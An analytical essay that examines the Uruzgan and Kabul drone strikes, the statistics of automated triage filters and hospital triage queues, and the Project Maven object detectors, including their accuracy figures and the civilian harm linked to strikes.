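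The commander also had reasons for alarm beyond the video. His controller passed on intelligence that a group to the north was trying to join another force moving on Khod. His outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack. At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Somebody reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and children within 25.

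The number of dead remains uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. Holder writes that elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead, while the military, using its own procedures, identified only 15 or 16. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the army made 23 compensation payments to bereaved families. That matches the elders' count, although an army may pay without confirming each death. At the time of the strike, the vehicles were between about 11 and 21 kilometres from Khod, depending on the estimate. By every estimate, they were much farther away than when the gunship had found them.

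### Why overload explains little of the Uruzgan strike

McHale called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He concluded that the crew had ignored or played down any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander useful analysis. At Kandahar, the captain on night duty had been in the job for three weeks. He acknowledged each message from the field but woke none of his superiors. The headquarters log has no entries for two hours from 05:36.

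In January 2011, Air Force and Army officials gave *The New York Times* a different explanation. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that the officials saw information overload as an underlying cause of the crew's mistake. The crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and in this account they failed to focus on the reports of children amid so much else. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry said the deaths could have been avoided "if we had just slowed things down".

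The working conditions were demanding. Shanker and Richtel also describe a lieutenant at an Air Force intelligence centre in Virginia who watched ten screens for 12 hours a day, with up to 30 chats open and a pilot's voice in one ear. But the crew in Nevada noticed the children and argued about them, and the pilot reported them twice, in weaker terms. The coordinator also answered the lead screener's message that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking.

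Overload should also cause people to lose information of every kind, including reports of rifles. One of McHale's investigators found 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which they altered the screeners' assessments in that direction. This consistent pattern is much better evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence to fit an existing belief, than of overload. The crew also had time to reconsider, because the vehicles stood still for about 45 minutes from 07:25.

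The ground controller was already leaning towards an attack when the Predator arrived, so the belief did not originate with the crew in Nevada. Their squadron commander made this point in protest, and the transcript supports him. Gregory thinks that both he and McHale were partly right, because the crew took over an interpretation from others and then strengthened it. Holder puts more weight on the task the crew was given. The rules of engagement required evidence of hostile intent, so the controller asked the crew to find weapons, and nobody asked them to find out who the passengers were. A crew with that assignment can work conscientiously for hours without testing the assumption behind it. Holder concedes that one incident can't show how common this is, and he does not claim that the crew knowingly misdescribed civilians.

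The video's poor resolution made the mistake easier. The screeners reported no women, although women were in the vehicles and one later recalled getting out to pray. They also helped to confirm rifles that did not exist. Even if the crew had relayed every screener's message word for word, the commander would still have been partly misinformed. But people drew different conclusions from the same poor video. The lawyer at Kandahar called the picture "fairly poor" and reasoned that anybody recognisable as a child in it must be quite young, while the crew took the blur as a reason to doubt that there were any children.

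Someone who was not handling chats and radio calls could also misread the feed. The special operations commander at Bagram walked into his operations centre, looked at the video and became convinced that the vehicles were closing in on Khod, although an icon in the corner showed their actual direction. He telephoned Kandahar to press for an attack.

Confirmation bias explains most of what the crew did. The doubts of the Florida screeners and the Kandahar lawyer never reached the one person who needed them because communication broke down.

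### Eight hours behind a white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport during the US evacuation. Three days later, officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound (Khan, 2023, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, *The New York Times*).

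The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. A strike cell in Qatar followed him for about eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told reporters that the cell had been dealing with several streams of threat information and tracking several vehicles at once.

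The analysts saw Ahmadi receive a computer bag, and they knew that the airport bomber had used one. They also saw him fill large containers with water for his home and mistook them for explosives, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. One of his stops was his employer's office, which the strike cell did not recognise. In the afternoon he drove home, and a Hellfire missile hit the car in the courtyard, killing three men and seven children.

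The clues that seemed to incriminate Ahmadi were weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kabul had 10,000 white Corollas, one of which belonged to a bomber. If one innocent driver in ten handles a computer bag during the day, about 1,000 innocent drivers match that clue. If one in ten of those also loads heavy containers, about 100 match both, so a driver who matches both has roughly a 1 percent chance of being the bomber. Analysts who had already settled on one car weren't watching the others, so they would naturally find each match impressive.

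The stop at the compound was the only clue that could have been strong, and it was mistaken. The inspector general thought the intelligence had probably been sound but was wrongly connected to a particular house and car. Later reporting cited by Just Security suggested that the military still did not know where the building in the original intelligence was. The inspector general also admitted that US forces had never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*. The eight hours they spent watching Ahmadi therefore did nothing to reduce any threat that car posed.

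The children were harder to see. The inspector general found that a careful study of the video showed signs of a child at the house two minutes before launch, but he called this "100 percent not obvious". He later told *The New York Times* that two children were visible nine seconds before launch. Nine seconds gives an analyst very little time to notice a child, speak up and stop a missile, but two minutes might have been enough. Just Security calls his judgement remarkably generous, since the United States had been carrying out such strikes for two decades, and asks why no trained person was looking specifically for children.

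CIA analysts reportedly saw signs of children, but they worked elsewhere and their warning did not arrive in time. The support teams operating the surveillance aircraft could add context only through a secure chat. The strike cell's communications therefore had much the same weakness as those in Uruzgan, where distant analysts sent written messages to decision-makers who had already formed a view.

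The inspector general attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*), which seems right on the public evidence. Overload may have contributed more than in Uruzgan, because the strike cell was following several possible threats at once. But the inspector general published no account of what the analysts missed because they were busy, and his full report remains secret. Picture quality probably mattered for the children but hardly at all for Ahmadi, whose car, bag and containers the analysts saw clearly enough. Time pressure also played a part. Analysts preparing a planned strike can watch a person for days and learn their routine, which in this case might have revealed that Ahmadi drove to an aid office for work.

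The Pentagon's first public statements were also wrong. Officials claimed that secondary explosions showed the car had carried explosives, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Al Jazeera and other outlets were already reporting ten civilian deaths, but the Pentagon accepted that figure only weeks later, after newspaper investigations.

Within minutes of the strike, analysts reported that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead, Khan writes. Their assessments appear in 66 redacted pages from Central Command's own investigation, which *The New York Times* sued to obtain and published in January 2023. The investigators never finished their work, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), so the pages are better evidence of what analysts believed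 that day than of who was responsible.

### How much live viewing catches

The inspector general's team found the child by reviewing the recording, which the strike cell had no chance to do. People had long known that live viewing misses a good deal. In September 1999, Stephen Long gave a briefing for the National Motion Imagery Program, an American effort to set standards for military video. His slide *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value* cited recent British studies in which people watching live extracted only 30 percent of the intelligence available in the imagery.

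The figure deserves caution because the slide does not identify the studies or their method of counting the "available" intelligence, and because Long was arguing for more investment in later analysis. Much of the missing 70 percent may also have been useless to the unit that requested the video. A second viewing helps only if the viewers are open to a different answer. In Uruzgan, the screeners reviewed their first report of a child within a minute or two and then reported two children, but this did not change the crew's minds.

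### What investigators recommended

After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He approved tougher training scenarios before deployment, standard terminology and a mobile team to train command posts. Because McHale was running an Army investigation, he could not recommend discipline for the Air Force crew, and McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate them. The US Air Force (2010) replied that it was reviewing the report, attributed the incident to problems of communication and experience in both ground and air units, and noted that its drone had not fired.

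Some of the changes concerned vocabulary. The crew had called the passengers "military-aged males", which McHale thought implied that all adult men were combatants. He recommended banning the term, and McChrystal agreed. Army guidance also came to warn that a word such as "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent. These changes were sensible, because the commander had needed descriptions but received labels. They may not have lasted, since Gregory notes that a journalist found that the term and the attitude persisted in 2013.

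The inspector general made three recommendations after the Kabul strike: a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing within the strike cell and with its supporting teams, and a better check for civilians before a strike. The first might involve a red team, whose job is to argue that the target is innocent. In Uruzgan the screeners had played a similar role informally, and the crew overruled them. A red team would probably have to speak directly to the person authorising the strike and have enough standing to delay it.

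He limited his recommendations to urgent self-defence strikes in cities. Just Security objects that the errors he found, especially confirmation bias, could occur in any drone strike. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that investigators had made the same recommendations many times after similar incidents.

In December 2021 the military decided not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike, a decision Human Rights Watch (2021) called a cause for deep concern. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly through department-wide procedures to counter confirmation bias and prevent the misidentification of targets.

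## How a triage filter sorts data, and the arithmetic of what it discards

The people watching in Uruzgan and Kabul saw the video but misread it. A triage filter adds an earlier stage, in which software selects what people will look at. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many targets the software misses and how few of those a careful reviewer can recover.

### Scores, thresholds and base rates

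Automated sorters share a basic design, whether they handle drone video, phone records or written reports. The software scores each item by how closely it resembles what the user wants. Items scoring above a threshold are called flags and go to reviewers, and the rest go to the discard pile.

No threshold separates targets from harmless items perfectly, because their scores overlap. A missile launcher under a camouflage net may score lower than a farm lorry carrying pipes. A threshold low enough to catch the launcher then also lets in the lorry and everything that scores between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND study for the Pentagon, compares the threshold to a knob on an embassy's perimeter alarm, which can be set so high that the alarm reacts to every passing bird or so low that it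 misses a real intruder.

Suppose an agency cuts a day's satellite images into 100,000 small squares, or tiles, and 100 of them contain a target. The filter can run at either of two thresholds.

| Quantity | Formula | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | targets ÷ all tiles | 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Recall | flagged targets ÷ all targets | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
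| False-alarm rate | flagged harmless tiles ÷ all harmless tiles | 999 ÷ 99,900 = 1% | 300 ÷ 99,900 = 0.3% |
| Precision | flagged targets ÷ all flags | 90 ÷ 1,089 = 8% | 70 ÷ 370 = 19% |

A filter that catches 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless tiles sounds excellent. But there are 99,900 harmless tiles, so the lower threshold produces 999 false alarms and only 90 real flags. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

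precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision therefore depends heavily on how rare the targets are. If half the tiles in a supplier's test contained targets, the same filter would score 99 percent on precision, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong in use. The problem is just as serious when software searches a whole population for a few people, as the NSA's SKYNET programme did with phone records.

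Accuracy, the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate on these tiles, compared with 99.0 percent for the filter at its lower threshold. In a similar example from Ish and colleagues, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, 10 of them useful, and has time to look at 100. A filter with 98 percent accuracy helps the analyst find three useful images a day, but a filter with 99 percent accuracy helps find only one, because it misses nine-tenths of the useful images.

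### What reviewers can and cannot correct

Suppose the agency's analysts can review 500 tiles a day. At the lower threshold, they could review only 500 of the 1,089 flags, and a random selection would include about 41 targets. The agency does better with a higher threshold, which produces about 370 flags, including 70 targets. If the analysts recognise 90 percent of those targets, they find 63.

They miss 37. They looked at seven of these and rejected them, and nobody showed them the other 30.

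This is still far better than having no filter, since 500 tiles chosen at random would contain, on average, half a target. The 30 unseen targets limit what human review can achieve, but they don't weaken the case for using a filter, which is very strong whenever people can review only a tiny share of the data.

Recall after both stages is the filter's recall multiplied by the analysts' recall, or 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so it can never exceed the filter's. Out of 100 targets, the analysts find 63, and perfect analysts would find 70. Better training, a second opinion on every flag and a longer look at each tile could therefore add at most seven targets in total.

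Human review guards against acting on the filter's 300 false alarms, because analysts see them all and can reject them. It can't recover a real target that the filter scored too low, because analysts never see that tile. The agency's records won't reveal these misses either, since they list only the 370 flags and 63 confirmed finds. A report that 99.97 percent of the discarded tiles contain no target would be accurate, but with one target in about 3,300 tiles, someone would have to sample a great many to notice the loss.

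### How staffing comes to set the threshold

In this example, the agency raised the threshold because its analysts had time for only 500 tiles, without anyone deciding that missing 30 targets a day was acceptable.

Ish and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as people can review. If the filter flags more, analysts have to choose among the flags without its help, and if it flags fewer, they use their remaining reviews on discarded items picked at random. By this rule, 370 flags is slightly too few. If the analysts used the other 130 reviews on tiles just below the threshold, they would see about four more targets.

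Their model deliberately leaves out the harm done by a miss. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The harm from a miss depends on what the missing report would have changed, which is very hard to estimate, and for a missile warning it would involve weighing lives against working hours. Their reasoning seems sound to me, but it means the harm from a miss can affect the threshold only through an earlier decision about how many analysts to employ. They suggest making that decision with a curve that shows what share of the useful items people find at each level of reviewing. On the curve for their demonstration filter, reviewing 20 percent of items finds about 90 percent of the useful ones, and finding nearly all of them takes twice the staff.

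At the higher threshold, analysts review about six tiles for each target they find. The lower threshold would add 719 reviews and, if analysts still recognise 90 percent of the targets they see, 18 finds, or about 40 reviews per extra find. At a minute a tile, those 40 minutes are well worth spending on a missile launcher but may be too much for a parked lorry. An agency that would gladly spend 40 minutes to find a launcher, but has staff for only 500 reviews, is setting its threshold according to its budget. If half the analysts then move to another crisis, the threshold has to rise again and the filter will discard more launchers, even though the agency values them as much as before.

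### What the example assumes

The figure of 63 assumes that the filter and the analysts err independently, so that analysts recognise the same share of flagged targets as they would of all targets. But both probably miss targets in the same blurred or shaded tiles. Suppose the analysts would miss 10 of the 100 targets if they saw every tile. If the filter has discarded those 10, the analysts will recognise all 70 flagged targets. If all 10 are among the flagged targets, they will recognise only 60.

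Whether errors are independent matters much more when there are several chances to find a target. If a launcher stays in place for three days and each day's errors are independent, the chance that it escapes detection on all three is 0.37³, or about 5 percent. If the filter misses it because of a camouflage net, the filter will probably make the same mistake each day, and the chance stays near 30 percent.

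The example also treats all targets as equally important, although an enemy is likely to hide its most valuable equipment best. And it assumes that analysts reject every false alarm. If they accepted 5 percent of the 300, they would report 15 nonexistent targets along with the 63 real ones.

Finally, the agency needs to know the filter's recall, but can only estimate it from test images. Ish and colleagues point out that the test may contain no pictures of a particular enemy tank, or the enemy may introduce a new model afterwards. Even if the test images are representative, a recall estimate of 70 percent from a test with 100 targets has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so anywhere from 21 to 39 targets a day could go unseen.

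### Ranked queues and the cases at the back

An agency can have the filter rank every tile instead of applying a fixed threshold, and let analysts work down the list. This uses all 500 reviews every day, whereas the number of flags above a fixed threshold varies with what arrives. The drawback is that whether a tile is reviewed now depends on the other tiles that day. If an armoured division moves, hundreds of tiles full of tanks could push a lone launcher from 400th place to 900th, even though its score has not changed.

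If reviewers eventually reach the bottom of the list, a low rank only delays an item's review. The best evidence on such delays comes from hospitals, where triage software moves scans with suspected emergencies to the front of a radiologist's queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these tools.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, calculate the average wait of patients who have the disease as

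recall × (average wait if flagged) + (1 − recall) × (average wait if unflagged).

In the main example from Thompson and colleagues, one radiologist takes ten minutes per image and is busy 80 percent of the time. One patient in ten has the disease, and the software has 95 percent recall and an 11 percent false-alarm rate. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 40 minutes without the software. With it, flagged patients wait about two minutes and unflagged patients about 49, so patients with the disease wait about four minutes on average. This matches the saving of roughly 36 minutes that Thompson and colleagues report for these settings. They also mention a saving of about an hour at this workload, which can't be right if the original wait was 40 minutes. But the 5 percent of sick patients whom the software misses wait about nine minutes longer than they would have without it. The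 average over all patients is still 40 minutes, because the software changes only the order in which their images are read.

A busier clinic benefits more, and the benefit disappears if the software flags everybody or nobody. Hospital data support the claim about workload. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared scans for blood clots in the lungs before and after a Chicago hospital installed triage software. Reports on patients with clots arrived about 22 minutes sooner during working hours, but turnaround did not change significantly on nights and weekends, when fewer scans arrived. The model had predicted savings of about 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes on nights and weekends. The study did not measure how waiting times changed for everyone else.

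Averages can hide very long waits for patients whom the triage software misses. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using data from a Hamburg hospital. For patients with a collapsed lung, the average time to a report fell from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the cases that the software missed went to the end of the list. Lowering the threshold so that the software missed only 5 percent of collapsed lungs, instead of 18 percent, raised the longest time further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because the remaining misses now had more false alarms ahead of them. A limit on waiting, after which any X-ray went to the front, brought the longest time down to 979 minutes and raised the average by only three minutes.

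Triage software can also delay urgent cases it was not designed to find. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models a queue in which software looks for blocked brain arteries but not for bleeding around the brain. At the setting that saves the most time for patients with blockages, those with bleeding wait up to about 15 minutes longer on average. At a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms, their delay grows to about 50 minutes. A filter that looks for launchers would similarly delay a picture of something important that nobody had thought to ask for.

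These delays can disappear if software also speeds up the reading. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays twice, the second time with a ranked list and software that drafted reports. The median time per report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and the radiologists finished even normal X-rays sooner. The study can't separate the effect of ranking from that of faster reporting, but a similar gain in speed would let the agency's analysts review all 1,089 flags at the lower threshold. It might also make them less thorough. The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47 percent of cases but added one in only 3 percent. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have searched less carefully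 for what it had not marked. The study did not assess diagnostic accuracy.

Hospitals eventually read every scan, but an agency that receives 100,000 tiles a day and has time to review 500 cannot do the same. After reviewing the 370 flagged tiles, its analysts have time for only 130 of the other 99,630, so at that rate one day's discards would take them more than two years. A limit on waiting time would not help analysts find the missed targets, because almost every tile would reach the limit and move to the front together. Ranking a tile low therefore usually has the same effect as discarding it.

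## Object detection in drone video and imagery: Project Maven

Triage filters usually score drone video and satellite pictures using an object detector, software trained on examples to mark vehicles, people and other things in an image. The best-known military detectors belong to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to ease the workload of analysts who watched drone video. Maven's detectors have found people and vehicles that human watchers missed, but they have also performed badly in surroundings that differed from those in their training pictures.

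### How a detector turns a picture into a flag

To train a detector, people first draw a rectangle around every lorry, tank or person in thousands of pictures and label what is inside. A neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, then predicts rectangles and labels for the same pictures. A training program gradually adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to what people marked. One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). Project Spotter, a British programme for satellite images, had 25,000 labelled objects by early 2024, *Model major-general* reports. If the labellers had no category for ambulances, the detector will label an ambulance as a van or miss it.

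The network processes one frame at a time. For each object, it gives the position of a box, a class such as "truck", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence of 0.8 can be read as an 80 percent chance of being right only if somebody has checked the scores against pictures of the same kind.

The network often puts several boxes on one lorry, so the software compares them by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels that share 80 cover 120 in total, which gives 0.67, and the software would normally keep only the one with the higher confidence score. Testers use the same ratio to decide whether a detection counts as correct, commonly requiring at least 0.5, so a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on the threshold they choose.

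A threshold then removes the boxes with low confidence. In video, the software also tracks objects. It predicts where each one should be in the next frame and matches it to the nearest box. Tracking helps a good deal with brief errors. Suppose a detector marks a walking man in 30 percent of frames and wrongly marks a certain bush in 2 percent. If the software flags an object only after three detections in ten frames, it will flag the man 62 percent of the time and the bush less than 0.1 percent. But that calculation treats the frames as independent, and at 30 frames a second the bush looks the same in all ten, so the real gain is smaller until the drone moves and films the bush from another side.

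The analyst sees boxes drawn over the video or dots on a map, and can accept, reject or correct them. Developers use the corrections as new labels to retrain the network. But analysts mostly correct the boxes they are shown. They will notice a man the detector has missed if they are watching the whole picture, as Maven's first users were, but not if the software has selected the clips. In that case, retraining on their corrections reduces false alarms but does very little to reduce missed detections.

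### From one drone feed to the whole military

Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted a narrow project that would show the Pentagon what AI could do. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the problem he chose: five people might stare at one drone feed all day and still miss a lot. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. It impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. Kraus (2026) gives this history in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

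Maven sent its first detectors to Somalia by the end of that year. The special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, they later found that the software could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it marked somebody hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Its detections were still wrong more than half the time, but it could still be useful because an analyst can dismiss a false detection at a glance, and a person the screeners miss may be about to shoot somebody.

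Google supplied some of the early algorithms. In 2018 its employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract, but Kraus recounts that Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Cukor had hoped Google would build him a battlefield map showing the detections. He took the idea to Palantir, whose version became the Maven Smart System.

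Around 2020 Maven also began training detectors on satellite photographs, because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. That summer soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested a detector at a base in North Carolina. It scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers confirmed the target, and a rocket destroyed it. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) calls this the first time American soldiers had hit a target that an AI program found. By early 2024, according to Central Command's chief technology officer, Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

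Much of the imagery work has since moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Kraus writes that the official who took over the agency in 2022 was a pointed sceptic of Maven but came to support it within a few years. NGA claims large gains in volume and speed, including 40 percent more imagery sorted in a year. That figure measures output, so the detector could be missing more than before. It also doesn't show that the backlog shrank. Suppose the agency had been sorting 100 of every 1,000 images and now sorts 140. If arrivals rose by a tenth, to 1,100, the number left unsorted would still grow from 900 to 960.

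### What the accuracy figures measure

The most quoted comparison between Maven and human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of that report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, falling to 30 percent in snow. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives, at third hand, worse figures from Manson's book for the first generation of models.

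| Reported result | Conditions | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong more than half the time | Early use, after the first deployment in Somalia | Kraus |
| Below 30% accuracy, at times below 10% | First-generation models in new terrain | Bot Mutiny |
| 70% success, falling to 30% | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |
| About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | Identifying tanks, reported in 2024 | Kyiv Independent |
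| 30% | The same task in snow | Kyiv Independent |

These results can't be compared to show progress because they seem to use different measures. "Wrong more than half the time" describes precision, while correctly identifying a tank 60 percent of the time sounds more like recall. "Accuracy" and "success" could mean either. None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate with its result, which matters because a detector can reach almost any recall if its users tolerate enough false alarms.

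If 60 and 84 percent are recall rates, soldiers who have time to look at every image should do so, because they would find 84 percent of the tanks, compared with about 50 percent (0.60 × 0.84) if they looked only at the images the detector flagged. But soldiers who can look at only a tenth of the images, chosen at random, would find about 8 percent. To find as many tanks as they would by checking the flagged images, they would have to look at 60 percent of all the images, or 30 percent in snow, assuming that they have time to check every flag and that the errors are independent. They can look at only a far smaller share of satellite imagery. So the detector could be well worth using even if it is clearly worse than a soldier at recognising tanks, as long as nobody assumes that the unflagged images contain no tanks.

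The figures are also old. Bloomberg described the technology as improving, and detectors in 2026 are probably better, at least in places where American forces have been collecting pictures, but how much better is not publicly known. Kraus's July 2026 review covers Maven's spread through every branch of the US armed forces but has no newer measurement.

### Why a detector fails somewhere else

A detector learns whatever correlates with the label in its training images, including the background. The models that did well in Afghanistan had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground, and their success rate fell by more than half in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle. Snow has a similar effect because it changes the contrast around a vehicle and may cover part of its outline.

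Camouflage nets are designed to break up that outline. Damage can also do so, and *Point, click, destroy* mentions that the algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. The sensor's angle matters too, because a lorry's wheels and windscreen are visible from a low drone, but from directly overhead the lorry is little more than a rectangle. In a satellite picture where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide occupies only about 23 pixels by 12.

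Retraining can fix much of this where examples exist. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or to tanks. In Bateman and Manson's account, the American team gathered more satellite images, called on Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained them overnight on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. They soon began finding targets to share with the Ukrainians. The column was an unusually easy case, with many tanks in the open on a road, and I expect this retraining to help less with a single tank under trees.

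A drop in a detector's performance is hard for analysts to notice when they see only its flags. In the tile example, the filter found 70 of 100 targets and raised 300 false alarms, so analysts received 370 flags. If recall fell to 30 percent on new terrain and the false alarms stayed the same, they would receive 330 flags, and their confirmed finds would fall from 63 to 27. Unless somebody had tested the detector on labelled pictures of the new terrain, analysts could not tell whether it was missing targets or the enemy had moved away.

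Some planners accept weak detectors in certain places. Manson says people have told her that, in a war at sea, civilian ships would have had time to leave, so an algorithm would only need to register that something was there. This argument relies on base rates, since even a poor detector will have high precision if nearly every ship in an area is hostile. It therefore depends on the civilians having left, which the detector can't confirm.

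### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. A farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends, about 300 metres away. Most of the American surveillance covered the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the friends' vehicle, killing both of them. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

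Maven's part in this became public only with Manson's book. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm, Shabibi (2026) combines the book's account with what Barakat had told the American broadcaster NPR, and treats the detected vehicle as Barakat's. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Shabibi is right about the vehicle, the detector worked as its designers intended. It found a vehicle that people had overlooked, which would have counted as a success in a test. Shabibi writes that Maven could recognise enemy personnel and vehicles, but the shape of an ordinary civilian vehicle does not show whose side its passengers are on. Someone had to infer that during a raid, about a vehicle the software had just flagged. It is not clear from the published accounts what else the commander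 knew or how long he had. They do suggest that a detector can endanger people by finding them, since the three men might have driven home if the software had not flagged their vehicle.

Maven's supporters make the opposite claim about the 2021 Kabul strike, in which Maven had no part. Kraus quotes one team member who asserted that the ten civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone feeds. A detector might conceivably have marked the child who was visible on the video two minutes before launch. But it would not have corrected the original mistake, because the analysts already knew they had found a white Corolla, and labelling it "car" would not have helped them determine whether it was the right one.

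### Did early Maven make strikes in Somalia more or less harmful?

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny relays the counts, which come from Airwars.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
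| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). That difference of roughly 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11, so it could easily be chance.

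The rise in strikes had other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) dates the looser rules to March 2017, well inside the "before" period, so the "before" column includes months under both the old rules and the looser ones.

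Strikes in Somalia were also increasing before any detector arrived there. Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). The biggest increase was in 2017, and Maven arrived only near the end of that year. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year.

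The first operators in Somalia disconnected the software, so December 2017 marks its delivery, and its real use began at some unknown later time. Human error explains at least one of the worst cases in the "after" period. On 1 April 2018, a drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who were riding in a pickup truck. The task force had watched everyone who got in and out, and had mistaken the mother and child for one adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's inquiry described the Americans as confused and some of them as inexperienced.

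Airwars's counts have changed. In February 2020, it put the minimum number of civilians killed in Somalia since 2007 at 71, while the US command for Africa acknowledged two. The minimums in the new comparison add up to 104 for just four of those years. Airwars has presumably added or reclassified cases since, which is normal for this kind of record, but if it found more new evidence for one period than for the other, the ratio between the two periods' counts would change.

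The comparison can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it can. Establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible", according to the investigation, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but readers may take it to mean that AI caused the rise. That is plausible, since a system built to find more targets faster could well lead to more strikes, but looser rules would produce the same pattern.

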